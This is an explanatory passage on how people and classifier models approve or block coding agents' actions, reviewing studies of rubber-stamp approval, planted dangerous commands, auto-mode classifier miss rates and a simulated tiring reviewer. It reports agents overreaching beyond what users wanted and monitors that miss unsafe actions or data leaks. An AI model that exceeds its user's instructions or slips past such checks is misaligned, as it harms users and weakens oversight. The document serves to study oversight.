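More experienced users also rely more on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each step beforehand. That can work when a mistake is easy to fix afterward, such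 as a badly written function, but interrupting an agent that has already deleted a database doesn't restore the data.

As with the drug alerts that doctors override, the approval rate alone does not show whether the decisions were right. If only 3% of requests should be refused, a perfectly careful user would still approve 97%.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment to find out how well people check approval requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The company gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions. The following table is based on the published totals.

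| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing to the classifier's result.

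The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for the classifier in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100%.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval requests from coding agents. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

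Developers who check an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code the agent wrote, the share was 61%. It was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. People who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and approve more quickly, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample does not represent all developers.

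### Software that approves in the user's place

Both companies now offer to have a second language model decide most requests instead of the user. In Claude Code's "auto mode", edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files run immediately. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the case and can reverse the decision.

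Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real cases missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about nine of them along with 849 harmless actions, so about 1% of blocked actions would be dangerous. The two stages together would block about eight along with 40 harmless ones, raising that share to about 17%. The two stages' miss rate, which is also 17%, is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, of which about nine were missed, and its 95% confidence interval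 runs from about 8% to 30%.

When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. OpenAI's version works similarly. The reviewing model rejected seven of the 720 actions in the illustration. The agent found another way in four of these cases and stopped to ask in three.

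Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's model caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The second figure treats the user's approval as the right answer, so if a user approved a dangerous command without reading it, the model would be counted as correct for approving it too.

An independent test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about how far the agent should go. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues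 say their harder tasks explain the gap and the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's files and where data is going, so a new test might give different results.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Also, a language model graded the harm.

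Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reads every request. The company still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A threshold that asks about almost everything

The agents described so far use fixed rules or a model's yes-or-no judgment to decide when to ask for approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan, an independent researcher, instead gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, which makes it possible to test every threshold. Turan collected 125 actions a coding agent might take, such as installing a package, deploying software to a test server or running a disguised command to delete files. Most were chosen to be hard to judge. Simple rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the others. Actions that score below the threshold run at once, and the rest go to a person.

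Turan also labelled each action by hand and set a cost for each outcome.

| Turan's label | Actions | Cost if it runs without a request | Cost if a person is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

Running every action would give a total loss of 52 × 5 + 31 × 50, or 1,810, compared with 42 + 31, or 73, for asking about every action. With the first language model, no threshold gave a lower loss than always asking. A stronger model could let only a few actions run without approval.

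The rule that weighs the burden of a review against the harm of an error explains why. If an action is either safe or catastrophic, and a catastrophe counts 50 times as much as a review, asking is better whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The score could therefore save requests only by identifying actions that are at least 98% certain to be safe, which it could hardly do on these hard cases.

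The result also depends on the base rate. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as dangerous because they needed approval or should be blocked. Suppose instead that a developer's agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten should be blocked and the rest are safe. With the same penalties, asking about every action would give a total penalty of 10,000, while asking about none would give 500. Using a reasonably good score to decide when to ask would probably do better than either. Turan warns that a less extreme ratio between the penalties would also change the result. Developers should therefore not reuse this threshold for ordinary work.

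### A reviewer who tires

The costs in the table assume that a person who receives a request always answers correctly. Turan then drops this assumption and simulates a reviewer whose attention declines. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 50 requests. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 80% at the 60th and 20% at the 90th, and stays at 20% after that.

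Dangerous actions can now get through either because the software didn't send them for review or because a tired reviewer approved them. Turan tried every threshold and recorded the one at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through | Let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
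| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sends 90 of the 125 actions to the reviewer, and about 18 of the 83 dangerous actions still run. If the software asked about all 125, about 32 dangerous actions would run. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, about four of the 18 would run without review and the reviewer would approve the other 14. The 35 requests that the threshold removes are mostly harmless, and without them the reviewer reaches more of the dangerous actions while still alert.

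However, this result follows from the formula. If a reviewer caught the same share of dangerous actions regardless of how many requests came before, extra requests could only help. With a capacity of 125 or more, asking about everything would let no dangerous actions through. The simulation also has no clock, so the reviewer never recovers during a break or overnight. Turan says that the result comes from a model and not from observing people.

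The experiments on alert fatigue support Turan's assumption that reviewers' attention falls, and Anthropic's test gives a rough idea of how much. Its paid testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even early on, they did worse than Turan's reviewer at their most tired.

With these rates, the simulation shows almost no benefit from asking about fewer actions, because the reviewer approves most dangerous requests from the start. Suppose the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly. Asking about every action would let through about 90% of the dangerous ones, and asking about 72% of actions would let through about 89%. Real reviewers might catch more in Turan's queue, where two-thirds of actions are dangerous, than in a test with a single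 dangerous command per session.

Turan also used the same 125 actions to choose the best thresholds and to measure their results, so the 22% is probably too low even if the formula is right.

### Disagreement over what counts as risky

The percentages also depend on one person's labels. To see how far others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about company rules. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.52. The formula is

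kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two reviewers would agree by chance on a third of the actions, a kappa of 0.52 means they agreed on about 68%.

The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. The first therefore counted 38 dangerous actions and the second 80, so any threshold would have a different error rate for each reviewer. But Turan told the model to be cautious in one role and pragmatic in another, so the disagreement partly reflects those instructions. Real developers might agree more or less than these two reviewers did.

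Surveys suggest that real developers differ. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 23% of respondents would never let an agent delete files, while others would decide case by case, and 56% would always refuse commands with full control over the computer. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers give agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the answers, compared with only 2% for differences between kinds of work. Neither survey had people label the same set of actions, so neither gives a kappa to compare with Turan's.

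Some of the disagreement is about what the user has allowed, which a risk score for the command alone can't settle. Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions its classifier missed, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may or may not want the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

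### What a study with real users would have to measure

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared ways of overseeing an AI agent. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. Some were asked to approve or reject each action, some relied on an automatic check, and some wrote rules in advance for which types of action to allow, forbid or ask them about.

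People who wrote their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (the published counts imply about 40% versus 60%). They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", but approved most of the overreach when asked. Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions were overreach, so people had cause to stay alert. The study included only 18 actions, so it could not show how attention changes over a working day.

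To test Turan's result, researchers would have to assign developers at random to different thresholds while they work on their own projects. The main outcome would be the share of all dangerous actions that run, whether the software or the developer let them through. Researchers would plant requests, as Anthropic did, to measure how often developers approve dangerous actions. For each planted request, they would record how many requests came before it and how long ago the developer last took a break. They would also record how often developers refuse safe actions and how much time they spend on requests. To find the dangerous actions the software missed, people would have to check a random sample of the actions that ran without a request.

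Several developers would also have to read what the user had asked the agent to do and then label the same actions independently. Their kappa would replace the one from the language model, and researchers could recalculate the results with each developer's labels to see whether the best threshold changes.

The planted requests must be rare, or developers will start looking for them, so the study would need many sessions. If the share of dangerous commands that developers catch really falls from 17% to 5% during a session, a study with about 100 planted requests early in sessions and 100 late would have about a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 17% to 12% as reliably would take almost 800 of each.
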